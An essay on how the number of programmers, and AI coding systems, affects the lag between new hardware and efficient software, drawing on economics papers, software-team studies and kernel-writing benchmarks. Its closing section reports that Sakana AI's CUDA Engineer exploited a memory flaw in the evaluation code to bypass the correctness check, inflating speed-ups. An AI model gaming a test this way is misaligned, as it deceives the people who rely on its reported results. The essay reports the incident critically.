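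Epoch AI's author thinks the need for computing power makes runaway progress on fixed hardware less likely than he used to believe, but he doesn't rule it out. Past estimates of *r* credit researchers with gains that may have come from larger training runs, which probably biases those estimates upward. But better training data has produced much of the recent progress, and nobody knows how much extra hardware such improvements need.

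### If hardware stopped improving

Vinge (2005) described a future in which programmers would find out in practice how much more existing computers could do. In this scenario, which he called "Legacy Software Forever", hardware stops improving, either because engineers run out of ideas or because programmers can no longer manage the complexity of their programs. He imagined some programmers would be relieved to finally have time to do things right, but suggested they might be naive. Most of their work would be digging through old code or reinventing what it already did.

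The relieved programmers have a point about tuning. If chips stopped improving, waiting would no longer bring a faster one, so any lasting speed-up from tuning would be worth having if it saved more than the programmer's time cost. Programmers would also have only one generation of hardware to learn, and the libraries for it would not become obsolete.

Better algorithms are harder to predict. Between 2013 and 2021, Stockfish gained more from software than from hardware, while processors were improving fairly slowly. In AI, Ho and colleagues estimate that leading models would still gain about 0.3 points of ability a year if the computing used for training stopped growing, compared with 0.55 now. But this estimate comes from years in which that computing kept growing. If discovering or benefiting from the new methods required large machines, Gundlach and colleagues would expect software progress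 to slow once hardware progress did.

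## Would more programmers shorten the lag in principle?

In March 1998 Hanson asked Moravec whether AI would advance faster if most of its researchers lost their jobs. Moravec had argued that progress depends on how powerful a computer each researcher has. If so, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest should speed up progress.

Moravec calculated that taking the equipment of 99% of AI sites and giving it to the other 1% would make each remaining researcher's computer 100 times as powerful, a gain equal to about seven years of hardware progress. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that a tenth of the funding, shared among 1% of the researchers, would still give each of them ten times as much as before. Moravec then said that commercial competition would find "the optimum trade-off between faster typewriters and more monkeys",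 and four days later he sent a model.

### A thousand researchers or ten

In the model, a researcher and a workstation with full support each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. The price of computing power halves every year, so an ordinary workstation is powerful enough after about 20 years. Moravec then reduced the number of researchers in the model and shared the same $100 million hardware budget among the rest.

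| Researchers | Power per researcher | Full AI in year | Researcher-years until then | Output needed from each per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 20 | 20,000 | 1× |
| 500 | 2× | 19 | 9,500 | 2.1× |
| 125 | 8× | 17 | 2,125 | 9.4× |
| 10 | 100× | 14 | 140 | 143× |

The last two columns are not Moravec's. They assume that the discoveries take a fixed 20,000 researcher-years of work, however many people share it. (He also left out the saved salaries. If those went on hardware too, ten researchers would have about 200 times the power of a workstation each and could finish a year earlier.)

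The assumption that prices halve every year may have been optimistic. Grace (2015) quotes Moravec as writing by 2009 that cost reductions had slowed since 1990, though Grace knew of no evidence of this. A slower fall in prices would strengthen the case for firing people. If prices halved only every two years, a hundredfold advantage would equal 13 years of falling prices instead of just under seven.

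The model's dates hold only if the remaining researchers can make all the discoveries in time, and Moravec doubted that ten could. He thought information technology was repeating the evolution of the nervous system at about ten million times the original speed. He attributed this speed to hundreds of thousands of people making frequent small contributions and occasional large ones. Many of those contributions depended on luck, he wrote, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Even if the ten succeeded in year 14, most people might wait several more years, since few jobs would justify a computer that costs $10 million a year.

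### The missing production function

Hanson replied that the model was only a start and needed a production function, which is a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers achieves with a given amount of computing power. Without one, nobody can tell whether ten researchers with supercomputers would do better than a thousand with workstations.

He added that if extra workers caused no inefficiency, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. By the table's figures, a million people could do 20,000 researcher-years of work in about a week. Their wages would total no more than those of 1,000 people over 20 years, and nobody would have to pay for two decades of slower computers. The plan would fail in practice because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, people duplicate each other's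 work, and a million newcomers would have to learn the subject first.

Economists have since proposed functions of the kind Hanson wanted. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, make AI research output proportional to

*K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8

where *K* is the total computing power and *L* the number of researchers. Moravec's scenarios keep the total hardware budget fixed, so by this formula ten researchers would produce only 2.5% as much a year as a thousand. That is a strong argument against firing them, but the exponents don't come from watching what researchers discover. They come from the share of income that American research organisations pay to their staff, which matches the true exponent only if managers choose the best mix of people and equipment.

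Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests that people and computing can replace each other fairly easily. But the companies' models were also getting larger. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of the largest model, they found the opposite, that extra people achieve almost nothing without extra experiments. Both results are uncertain because the study had only 27 yearly observations and had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing.

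In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still described the shape of this function as unclear. It asked AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI models. It is similarly unclear how much adding programmers would speed up software's use of new chips. If machine time for test runs is the scarce resource, having ten times as many programmers will mostly lengthen the wait for the machine.

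### A lag function with invented numbers

A simple function shows what is at stake. Suppose a new chip needs 6 months of steps that nobody can share out, such as settling the instruction set and then writing the first compiler, and another 12 months of shareable work for 10 people. With *n* people, the lag in months is

6 + 12 × (10/*n*)^λ

where λ describes how well their efforts add up. If λ is 1, twice as many people do twice as much. If it is 0.5, their output grows as the square root of their number, so it takes four times as many people to do twice as much.

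| People | Lag if λ = 1 | Lag if λ = 0.75 | Lag if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 months | 73.5 | 43.9 |
| 10 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 |

The lag never falls below 6 months, just as a program can't run faster than its sequential part allows under Amdahl's law. Going from 1 person to 10 saves more than two years even under the square-root assumption, while going from 100 to 1,000 saves less than three months. Spreading programming skill should therefore shorten the lag most when hardly anyone can program the machine.

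Economists call the loss from crowding the "stepping on toes" effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) includes it in a model of innovation, where each extra research firm lowers the others' rate of discovery, but never by enough to reduce the total. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75, so that 100 times the research effort gives about 30 times the speed, and cites some evidence that the true value is above 0.5. It also cites an estimate that about half of the apparent crowding is a fall in average ability, because the most able people go into research first. If the same is true of programmers, ten times as many would have less than ten times the total skill, even without crowding.

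All such values of λ are uncertain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that researchers often can't find any measure of effort that predicts progress significantly better than assuming effort makes no difference (λ = 0). If effort counts only as its square root, each of Moravec's ten researchers would have to be only 14, rather than 143, times as productive with a computer 100 times as powerful.

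Progress can grow with only the square root of the number of researchers, even when nobody wastes effort on duplicate work. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which each of *N* researchers acts about once per unit of time, either taking one step beyond what they know or copying what someone else knows. If everyone can see who is ahead, only the leaders innovate while the others catch up, and knowledge advances at about √(2*N*/π) steps per unit of time. That is about 8 steps for 100 researchers and 25 for 1,000. With 100 researchers, only about 8% of their actions are new steps, and the rest are copying.

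By a formula that Nunn and colleagues derive, if the researchers can't see who is ahead and copy colleagues at random, a community of any size is at most 1.44 times as fast as one person working alone, even with the best division of time between innovating and copying. The model has no data behind it, and real programmers have some information about who is ahead, though not all of it. Still, the model gives good reason to expect that a large pool of programmers will shorten the lag much more if they publish their code and timings.

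### Adding people to a team

Making a team ten times larger can have a very different effect from making the pool of everyone who can program the machine ten times larger. A team works on one program, so its members have to agree on how the parts fit together. People in the pool can write unrelated programs or rival versions of the same one.

The best-known warning about teams is Fred Brooks's law, from *The Mythical Man-Month*, that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Brooks wrote it after his experience with IBM's late OS/360, and called it an outrageous oversimplification. In his example, a job is planned for three people over four months. The first quarter takes two months instead of one, so the manager adds two people. If one of the original three spends the third month training them, only two people do planned work that month. Five people then have one month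 left to do seven person-months of work, and they also need time to divide the job up again and test more parts. Brooks concluded that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined.

Communication gets worse as the team grows. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of *n* people has

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

links, which is 45 for 10 people and 4,950 for 100. Suppose each link takes up 1% of the working time of both people. A team of 10 then has 9.1 people's worth of time left for the job, a team of 50 has 25.5, and a team of 100 has 1. Real teams avoid this by splitting into groups with few links between them, but only if the program splits the same way. Brooks wrote that the number of independent subtasks limits how many people a project can use.

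He also allotted only a sixth of a schedule to writing code, a third to design and half to testing. If extra programmers sped up only the coding, an 18-month project would still take at least 15 months.

Large teams are also slow to build. Brooks's *Notes and References* cite an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can sustain staff growth of 30% a year. At that rate, going from 10 people to 100 takes almost nine years, which is longer than most of the lags the new staff are meant to shorten.

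Measurements of real teams conflict. In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues studied 201 open-source projects with 2 to 1,711 contributors. Among projects with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling the team was associated with 22–30% less output per member, measured by the amount of code changed. Total output therefore rose by a factor of 1.40 to 1.56, close to the 1.41 expected if output grew with the square root of team size. If the same rates held from 10 people to 100, the invented 18-month lag would fall to between 8.7 and 9.9 months. But team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in productivity, and larger code changes aren't necessarily better.

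*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues the opposite, that doubling a team more than doubles its output. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of projects. The paper compares a study of 56 popular projects, each with more than 50 active developers, with a study of 164 randomly sampled projects. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes another study, limited to projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which larger teams did better per person up to about 10 members.

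The same paper reports that projects are more productive when a few developers do most of the work and take in occasional contributions from others. The few developers handle the coordination, and the others can offer a fix without attending a meeting. *Brooks's Law*, an entry in a dictionary of programmers' slang, likewise calls the law incomplete and refers readers to the "bazaar", a loose style of open-source development.

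### More attempts from a wider pool

Programmers don't need to coordinate if each makes a separate attempt and somebody picks the best. Suppose many programmers each write a kernel for the same new chip, and the quality of their kernels follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The table shows how far above average the best kernel should be.

| Attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Speed compared with a typical kernel, if one standard deviation means twice as fast |
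|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | About 3× |
| 100 | 2.5 | Nearly 6× |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | More than 9× |

The returns diminish, but they don't turn negative the way they can in a team. Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds 1 standard deviation, and the next 900 attempts add only 0.7. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024), which models organisations that test many ideas, found a similar pattern. Adding untested ideas stayed valuable for a long time, whereas adding test capacity soon stopped helping much. The model assumed that the extra ideas were as good as the earlier ones.

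The assumption that attempts are independent and equally good on average may fail for programmers. Newcomers may be less skilled, and programmers' attempts may resemble each other. If half of the variation in quality comes from something they all share, such as a textbook or compiler, the best of 100 attempts is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, instead of 2.5 if the attempts were independent.

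Separate attempts also cost more in total. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three AI-run laboratories working in parallel reached higher accuracy sooner than one working alone, but cost $280 instead of $92. Some of the money went on similar experiments that the laboratories ran before seeing each other's results.

For rare discoveries, the waiting time matters more than the quality of the best attempt. Suppose each person who can program a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of finding a valuable new use for it. Ten people would take 100 years on average to find the first one, 100 people would take 10 years, and 1,000 people would take one year. This example puts numbers on Moravec's lottery ticket argument. As long as the chances are independent, ten times as many people cut the wait to a tenth, a much bigger improvement than the square root gives.

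### Which lag should shorten most

More programmers should help least with the first working software, because a few specialists with early machines have to write the compiler and libraries in sequence. The extra programmers become useful once those tools exist, when thousands of applications need converting and different people can convert them at the same time. Later applications might then run years sooner.

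The time to efficient software should shorten more. Programmers can write competing kernels independently, and anyone with the chip can check each kernel's output and time it, so finding the fastest correct one takes little work. However, no kernel can run faster than the chip's peak. Only people who understand the chip's caches and vector units, or their equivalents, have much chance of writing the fastest kernel, so a thousand people who know only Python would add few useful attempts.

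The time to new uses should shorten most with more programmers, at least when the hardware is ready and only the idea is missing. One person can have a good idea without coordinating with anyone, and the hardware's peak performance doesn't limit its value. Programmers from varied fields also help, because a biologist or an accountant knows about problems that a chip specialist has never met and is therefore less likely to duplicate the specialist's attempts. Their first code needn't be efficient, provided it runs fast enough to show that the idea works.

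Programmers can't supply everything a new use of computing power needs. If they have to wait eight years for a collection of labelled photographs, as partly happened with image recognition, 1,000 programmers will wait almost as long as 10 unless some of them help with the labelling.

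## What happened when computing skill spread?

In the clearest experiment on this question, researchers invited outside programmers to speed up a slow calculation, and within two weeks had a version that ran almost 1,000 times as fast. Most of the other evidence is about companies and jobs. Skill in two new technologies, Hadoop and TensorFlow, was associated with higher productivity or market value at some companies, but the studies didn't measure how fast any software ran. Expert jobs in new technologies take decades to spread across the United States, far longer than chip makers take to replace a chip.

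### A gene-sequence contest

Immune cells assemble their antibody genes. Each cell joins segments from three sets and alters some of the DNA letters, so fewer than 100 segments can produce about 10³⁰ different molecules. Researchers who read these genes must work out which segments went into each one, and a typical run produces about 100,000 sequences.

Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues (2013, *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems*) put this problem to TopCoder, a programming-contest website with over 400,000 members, after removing the biology from it. Contestants had to write a program that could identify the original pieces in 100,000 strings of letters, each made by joining one piece from each of three lists and changing some of the letters. They had one set of data to practise on. Each program they submitted received a score on a second, hidden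 set, and a third set, also hidden, was used to decide the prizes, so nobody could win by fitting a program to familiar data. Scores depended on both accuracy and speed, and the prizes totalled $6,000.

The contest drew 733 people, and 122 of them submitted a total of 654 versions of their code. They came from 69 countries. Just under half were professionals, the rest were students, and none were computational biologists. The researchers compared the contestants' programs with two existing ones on a 2009 iMac. The existing programs were MegaBLAST, a general tool from the US National Institutes of Health, and idAb, which one of the researchers had written for this task.

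| Program | Time for 1 million sequences | Speed compared with idAb |
|---|---|---|
| MegaBLAST | 15,623 seconds | 0.18× |
| idAb | 2,845 seconds | 1× |
| Average of the entries at least as accurate as these | 89 seconds | 32× |
| Three fastest entries | 16 seconds | 178× |

Thirty entries were more accurate than MegaBLAST, which identified 72% of the segments correctly, and 16 were more accurate than idAb, which identified 77%. Eight reached 80%, which is close to the maximum because some of the altered genes no longer contain enough information to identify their segments.

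Most of the gain didn't depend on a large crowd. The average accurate entry was 32 times as fast as idAb, and the fastest were five to six times as fast as that average. Picking the best of many attempts helped, as the best-of-*n* calculation predicts, but finding people with the right skill helped more. About one in eight of those who submitted code beat idAb's accuracy, so a random group of ten would have had roughly a 75% chance of including at least one who did.

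Part of the gain came from hardware that the existing programs had left idle. Three computer scientists went through the entries and found ten basic techniques. Most of these saved work, for example by using a quick comparison to discard unlikely segments before checking the rest carefully. But one used the processor's vector instructions to handle up to 16 letters at once, which neither MegaBLAST nor idAb did. Another packed several letters into a single operation, which MegaBLAST did but idAb did not. Lakhani and colleagues didn't measure how much each technique contributed, so it's unclear how much of the factor of 178 came from better use of the chip and how much from better methods. Entries that used more techniques scored higher, though this may only mean that better programmers knew more of them.

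The experiment had no control group. A single laboratory had written idAb, perhaps without caring much about speed, and nobody gave a performance specialist the same two weeks and scoring system. The result shows that outside programmers could do far better than the existing software, but not that a contest was the best way to find them. Lakhani and colleagues also disclosed that one of them worked for TopCoder and another had been its paid consultant during the contest.

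The prize money understates the contest's full cost. Contestants reported working an average of 22 hours each, or 2,684 hours in total, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. The prize money comes to about $2.24 for each of those hours, and it doesn't cover the time the researchers spent restating the problem, building the test data and designing a score that contestants couldn't exploit.

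In a later contest, much of this preparation required an expert. According to *Stepwise Distributed Open Innovation Contests for Software Development*, the organisers wanted to speed up PLINK, a program that looks for links between genes and diseases. They took one function out of about 98,000 lines of code so that contestants could understand and run it quickly, and required results within 0.1% of the original's. Somebody who knew PLINK well had to decide which function was worth speeding up. *Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions*, a review of such contests, credits their gains to people from outside the field, but recommends contests for well-defined tasks such as making an algorithm faster. Organisers have more reason to publish a success than a failure, so published contests probably make the method look more reliable than it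 is.

### Hadoop and the local supply of skill

Companies usually get skill by hiring, so the number of skilled people nearby may matter. Hadoop, a free program that spreads data processing over many ordinary computers, is a good test case. The hardware was also cheap, so one of the largest costs of using Hadoop was finding people who could run it.

*Big Data Investment, Skills, and Firm Value* (Tambe, 2016) uses the skills, employers and locations that people list on their LinkedIn profiles. More than 30% of workers with Hadoop skills worked in Silicon Valley, compared with 4% of all American IT workers. Between 2006 and 2011, companies that invested in Hadoop had about 3% faster productivity growth, but only if they already held a lot of data and were in places where other companies had also invested in Hadoop. Tambe found no measurable return elsewhere.

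Tambe's explanation is that early users of a new technology train each other's future staff. Before universities teach a skill, people learn it at work and take it with them when they change jobs. If so, location should stop mattering once the skill is common. Tambe found this for databases that use SQL, an older and widely taught language. Returns on SQL didn't depend on how many nearby companies had invested in it.

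Silicon Valley companies may also be better run or have better ideas, which would raise their returns even if local skill made no difference. Tambe found that companies that didn't use Hadoop did no better in places with a lot of Hadoop skill, so these places weren't simply good for every company. But companies with especially promising data projects might still have chosen to run them where the specialists were.

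Tambe's measure of investment causes a more serious problem for studying delays. He counted a company's employees with Hadoop skills, which was reasonable because staff were a large part of the cost. But a company that had bought the computers and couldn't hire anyone to program them would appear not to have invested at all, so his measure can't be used to identify the companies with the longest software lag.

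The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Tambe describes it using two different quantities. He gives both 3% faster productivity growth and an "output elasticity" of about 3%, which would mean that a company with twice as much invested in Hadoop produces about 2% more.

The retailer Sears provides more direct evidence about time. *Why It Pays to Be Where the IT Talent Already Is*, a short article by Tambe in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that a shortage of people with Hadoop skills held up the company's early use of the software. Suitable hardware and free software already existed while Sears waited for skilled people, though Tambe doesn't say how long it waited. Once Hadoop was working, Sears could analyse its loyalty-club customers every week, where each analysis had previously taken six weeks.

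Hadoop skill took years to become common. In Datanami's *Distributed Computing Tops List of Hottest Job Skills* (2016), a LinkedIn researcher says too few members worldwide listed skills like Hadoop in 2014 for the company to rank them, although US demand was already very high. The number of members listing them rose rapidly in 2015, nine years after the start of the period Tambe studied. Tambe told managers in places without specialists that they could keep using ordinary databases or wait for the skill to become cheaper. This resembles the choice between tuning a program and waiting for a faster chip, except that the wait is for other people to learn.

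### TensorFlow makes a skill easier to learn

On 9 November 2015 Google released TensorFlow, its software for building and training neural networks, as a free library. It could run the same network on a phone or on a large system with many graphics processors. Programmers could use it from Python and no longer had to know much about the chip. Rock (2022) argues in *Engineering value* that training neural networks had been a rare and highly specialised skill, and that TensorFlow made it one that many programmers could learn. The number of people adding deep learning to their LinkedIn profiles began to rise at about this time.

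Rock describes the effect with a simple model of who learns a new skill. Learning it costs 1/θ for a worker of ability θ, so it is worthwhile if the extra wage is more than 1/θ. If the extra wage is 0.5, only people with an ability above 2 will learn the skill. If a new tool halves the cost for everyone, people with an ability between 1 and 2 will learn it too. The pool grows, but the newcomers are all less able than the people already in it, though the tool could also make each of them more productive.

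Almost nobody outside Google expected the release, so Rock treated it as a natural experiment. He tracked publicly traded companies other than Google every quarter from 2014 to 2017. Companies that already employed people with AI skills presumably also had data and systems those people could use, so cheaper AI skill should have benefited them most. He compared the change in their market value after the release with the change at other companies. Each additional 1% of AI skill was associated with a gain of roughly $7 million to $11 million in market value after the release. The gain began near the end of 2015, with no obvious trend before it.

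Over the same period, however, Rock found no clear link between a company's AI skills and its productivity, meaning how much it produced from its staff and assets. He thinks investors were looking ahead. If AI specialists were going to be easier to hire, a company's existing data and systems would be worth more even before it had hired anyone. The result is therefore about expected profits, and doesn't show that companies had written better software by 2017 or written it faster.

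The rise in market value is also less impressive than it looks, because in the same calculations an increase in a company's AI skills went with a lower market value before the release, and the later gain almost exactly cancelled this out. Rock takes this as a sign that AI investment produced returns only after the skill became common. Investors may instead have become enthusiastic about AI in general at the end of 2015. Rock adjusted for each company's recent growth in value, which should remove some of the effect of that enthusiasm, and he found no similar jumps connected with other technical skills. He still couldn't be certain that TensorFlow was the cause, because his data are quarterly and other AI news may have arrived in the same quarter.

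His measure of skill depends on what people write about themselves. Someone who spent a weekend with TensorFlow and someone who had trained large networks for years could both list "deep learning". People could also have started listing a skill they already had because it became fashionable. Google searches and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, rose at about the same time as the LinkedIn figures. Interest in the subject therefore certainly grew, but ability is harder to infer from these sources.

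TensorFlow arrived eight years after CUDA and three years after AlexNet. It grew out of DistBelief, which Google started in 2011, so Google's programmers had several years with its predecessor before the public got TensorFlow. Outsiders could already use free libraries such as Theano, Caffe and Torch, but Rock considers them less stable and harder to use. So part of the delay for ordinary programmers was a wait for specialists to write a convenient library and give it away.

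### How slowly expertise spreads

TensorFlow spread unusually quickly. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2024) tracked how 1,286 technologies spread, including cloud computing, smartphones and machine learning. The researchers searched American patents for phrases that did not exist before 1970 and used Wikipedia to pick out those that described technologies. They then found 51 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned at least one of these technologies.

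For each of 917 urban areas, researchers divided the area's share of a technology's job advertisements by its share of all job advertisements. An area with 2% of all advertisements and 10% of those for machine learning would score 5. If a technology had spread evenly, every area would score 1, so more variation between areas means the technology is more concentrated. This variation fell by an average of 18.5% in the first ten years after a technology took off.

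Less-educated workers gradually got more of the jobs. When a technology was new, 57% of the jobs that mentioned it were of a kind that needs a college degree, compared with about 30% of workers who had one. Thirty years later, the figure was still 50%. Kalyani and colleagues worked out how long these changes would take to finish if they continued at the same pace:

| Change | Projected time after the technology takes off |
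|---|---|
| The areas that developed the technology lose their lead in low-skill jobs | 31 years |
| The same areas lose their lead in high-skill jobs | 45 years |
| Jobs spread evenly across the country | 54 or 82 years, depending on the method |
| The share of jobs needing a degree falls to the national average | 68 years |

The longer projections are rough, because the researchers had little data on technologies more than 30 years old.

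Many of these jobs have nothing to do with programming. A cinema employee who sells tickets with a tablet computer counts as working with a new technology. The researchers therefore separated jobs that involve using a technology from those that involve researching, developing or producing it, which are closer to the work of programming a new machine. Jobs using a technology spread more than two and a half times as fast. The original areas kept their lead in development jobs, with no statistically clear decline. (The sorting was crude. When people checked 1,000 advertisements by hand, the program had put only 63% of the development jobs and 68% of the others in the right group. Errors like these usually hide part of a real difference, so the true gap may be wider.)

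A technology can reach less-educated workers because they learn more or because the technology gets easier. Kalyani and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. As technologies matured, a smaller share of the jobs involved development, which accounted for about 22% of the fall in required skill. Requests for training or experience accounted for none of it. But job advertisements don't show what people learn after they are hired, so the study may underestimate training. It also measures the jobs companies wanted to fill rather than the people they hired.

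The number of programmers can grow quickly during these decades, even if most of them stay in the same few cities. Rock cites figures showing that machine learning rose from 0.1% to 0.5% of all job advertisements between 2013 and 2020. Location matters less for some tasks than for others. TopCoder's contestants could work from 69 countries because the researchers had turned the problem into one that contestants could solve without discussion. But a company that wants to redesign its business around its data probably needs people who can talk to the rest of the staff.

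### Chips with fewer programmers

Comparing chips with similar peak speeds but different numbers of trained programmers does not isolate the value of skill. Many more people know Nvidia's CUDA than know how to program AI chips from AMD or Huawei. But if programs reach a higher share of peak speed on Nvidia's chips, that may be because the programmers using them are more skilled, the chips and compilers have fewer faults, or Nvidia has spent more on libraries.

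Expert teams moved programs from Nvidia's chips to AMD's for the supercomputer Frontier, so this case comes close to holding skill constant. Many of their problems, such as faults in AMD's compiler and the different way its chips group threads, had little to do with a lack of skill. Teaching more people to use HIP would not have changed how the chips group threads, although more users might have found the compiler's faults sooner.

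A chip maker's spending on software can also be mistaken for its customers' skill. A customer who relies on Nvidia's cuDNN library might get better results than an equally skilled user of an AMD or Huawei chip whose maker had written less software for it. The comparison is further complicated because AMD's HIP resembles CUDA, so AMD can draw on many of the people who learned to program Nvidia's chips.

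A fairer test would give the same expert programmers equal time on each chip, then repeat the test with people who had never used either. The experts' results would mostly reflect the chips and their compilers. The difference between the experts and the newcomers would show how much skill each chip requires, and a good library should make that difference smaller. The test would also have to count the hours the chip makers' engineers spent helping.

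### Did skill come before the software?

The TopCoder researchers kept the problem and the computer the same and brought in new programmers, who then produced faster software in two weeks. This is good evidence that skill can shorten the time it takes to get efficient software, at least for a small calculation whose results a computer can check.

The first companies to use Hadoop trained many of the first specialists, who then made it easier for neighbouring companies to start. Adoption therefore increased the supply of skill, which in turn led to more adoption. A small group of experts wrote TensorFlow, and a much larger group then learned to train neural networks because the library made it easier. Standardisation, which Kalyani and colleagues found to matter more than training, likewise helps skill spread by making software easier to learn.

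Hardware can also increase the number of programmers. Many home computers of the early 1980s started up ready for commands in the Basic language, so a family that bought one for games also had what it needed to start programming. IBM's System/360 created demand for programmers too, beginning with the large team that wrote its operating system. In both cases, counts taken a few years later would show that programmers and programs had increased together, but not which increase had caused the other.

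If most new programmers appear because a convenient library exists, they can't help write its first version, and the lag before that version depends on a few specialists. Companies may be slow to benefit even once the library exists. Rock notes that reorganising production around a new technology can take decades, and Bresnahan and Greenstein similarly found that the redesign of work held back the move from mainframes.

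None of these studies recorded when new kinds of program first appeared, so they can't show whether a larger pool of programmers shortens the time to new uses more than it shortens the other lags. TensorFlow's release in November 2015 would be a good test case. A researcher could list the new uses of neural networks before and after the release and check how many came from people who learned the skill only once the library was free. If most came from people who were already using Theano or Caffe, the larger pool would have contributed little.

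## Do AI systems that write code shorten the lag?

A company can add AI programmers as fast as it can find computers to run them, without waiting for people to learn a skill. In tests, AI systems have roughly doubled the speed of untuned AI programs for tens of dollars per program. One programmer used AI systems to translate half a million lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. But this work was for chips that people already knew how to program, and developers who use AI tools increase the amount of code they write far more than the amount they release.

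### Writing and testing a kernel

Kernels suit AI programmers because a computer can check and time each attempt. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents 250 tasks based on this principle. In each task, a language model has to write a faster replacement for some ordinary PyTorch code. The code performs a single operation, such as matrix multiplication, in 100 tasks, performs several operations in a row in another 100, and runs a whole neural network in the remaining 50.

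The model decides which operations to replace and can write the new kernels in CUDA. A compiler translates them, and a test program runs the old and new code on five sets of random numbers. If the results match, it times both versions repeatedly. The score for a required speed-up *p* is

fast(*p*) = tasks with correct code more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch / all tasks

The table gives the score for *p* = 1, so a kernel counts if it is correct and faster than PyTorch by any amount. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were among the best models of early 2025.

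| Tasks | o1, one attempt | R1, one attempt | R1, ten rounds with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operation | 10% | 12% | 43% |
| Several operations | 24% | 36% | 72% |
| Whole network | 12% | 2% | 18% |
| All 250 | 16% | 20% | 50% |

In the ten-round version, R1 received its previous code, any error messages and a breakdown of the running time before each new attempt. It became good at fixing code that crashed. Kernels that ran but gave wrong answers were harder to fix, probably because a wrong answer gives less information about its cause than an error message does.

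Making more separate attempts also helped on some tasks. DeepSeek-V3 wrote code that ran faster than PyTorch's on 4% of the tasks with several operations when it had one try, and on 37% when it had 100. But on a group of 34 similar tasks with one operation each, it never produced a correct kernel, even in 100 tries. Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so they add less than the same number of independent programmers would.

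Some of the best kernels gained speed by doing less work rather than by using more of the chip. One task was to multiply by a diagonal matrix, in which every entry off the diagonal is zero. A model wrote a kernel that skipped the zeros and scaled each row. It ran 13 times as fast as PyTorch, and the same shortcut would help on almost any computer. Ouyang and colleagues found no kernel that successfully used the chip's matrix units, which provide most of its peak speed.

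Google's AlphaEvolve adds a form of evolution to the loop of writing and testing. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. The system picks earlier versions from a database and asks a language model to change them. It compiles and scores the results, then returns only the best correct versions to the database. It also keeps some variety among the programs so that one early success doesn't displace every other approach.

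The paper applies this method to calculations on encrypted data, using the chips Google designed for neural networks. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for research, lists matrix multiplication kernels, circuit designs and compiler-generated code among AlphaEvolve's other tasks. The same loop can therefore work on several stages from chip to user, if someone can write a reliable evaluator for each.

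### Three hundred attempts per task

A few weeks of work on the tools around AI models greatly improved their results. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested models on most of the KernelBench tasks and 14 harder tasks drawn from recent AI models. The test program ran eight attempts at once on each task. Whenever one finished, the program chose an earlier attempt, taking its speed into account, and prompted the model to improve it. Most models got 300 attempts per task.

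METR measured an average speed-up of 1.81 times on an H100 when it took the best result from three models that KernelBench had already tested. The original KernelBench attempts averaged 1.05 times on the same measure. A newer model, o3-mini, reached 1.81 times by itself, and the best results from all the models together averaged 2.01 times. If every attempt was slower than the original code, METR counted the speed-up as 1. Results were still improving after 200 to 300 attempts.

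AI-written kernels could make tuning worthwhile for programs that nobody would pay a specialist to tune. METR calculated that using o3-mini pays off if the program will run for more than about 27 hours on an H100. A human specialist often costs thousands of dollars per kernel, so hiring one pays off only if the program will run for much longer.

The gains would be smaller for a chip maker or a large laboratory, because the starting code was plain PyTorch, which specialists would tune for an important program. METR estimated that leading laboratories spend about five engineer-years making each new model design run efficiently, and didn't think its results could improve on that work.

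More than a year later, *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) still found that the models it tested rarely beat PyTorch's automatic compiler on tasks with a lot of arithmetic. They did better against uncompiled PyTorch on tasks limited by memory traffic, where they could combine several operations into one kernel and avoid sending intermediate results to the chip's main memory and back. A programmer who already uses the compiler may therefore gain little from using these models.

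### Speed-ups that came from the test

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The company reported that the system had sped up 186 of 250 tasks by a median factor of 1.52, and some operations by a factor of 50 or more. Clark (2025) recounts in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that the system had bypassed the check for correct answers.

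Sakana confirmed this and apologised. In a statement that appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and other loopholes in the tasks. It made its tests stricter and promised revised results. At least some of the original gains were false, so the first figures are unreliable.

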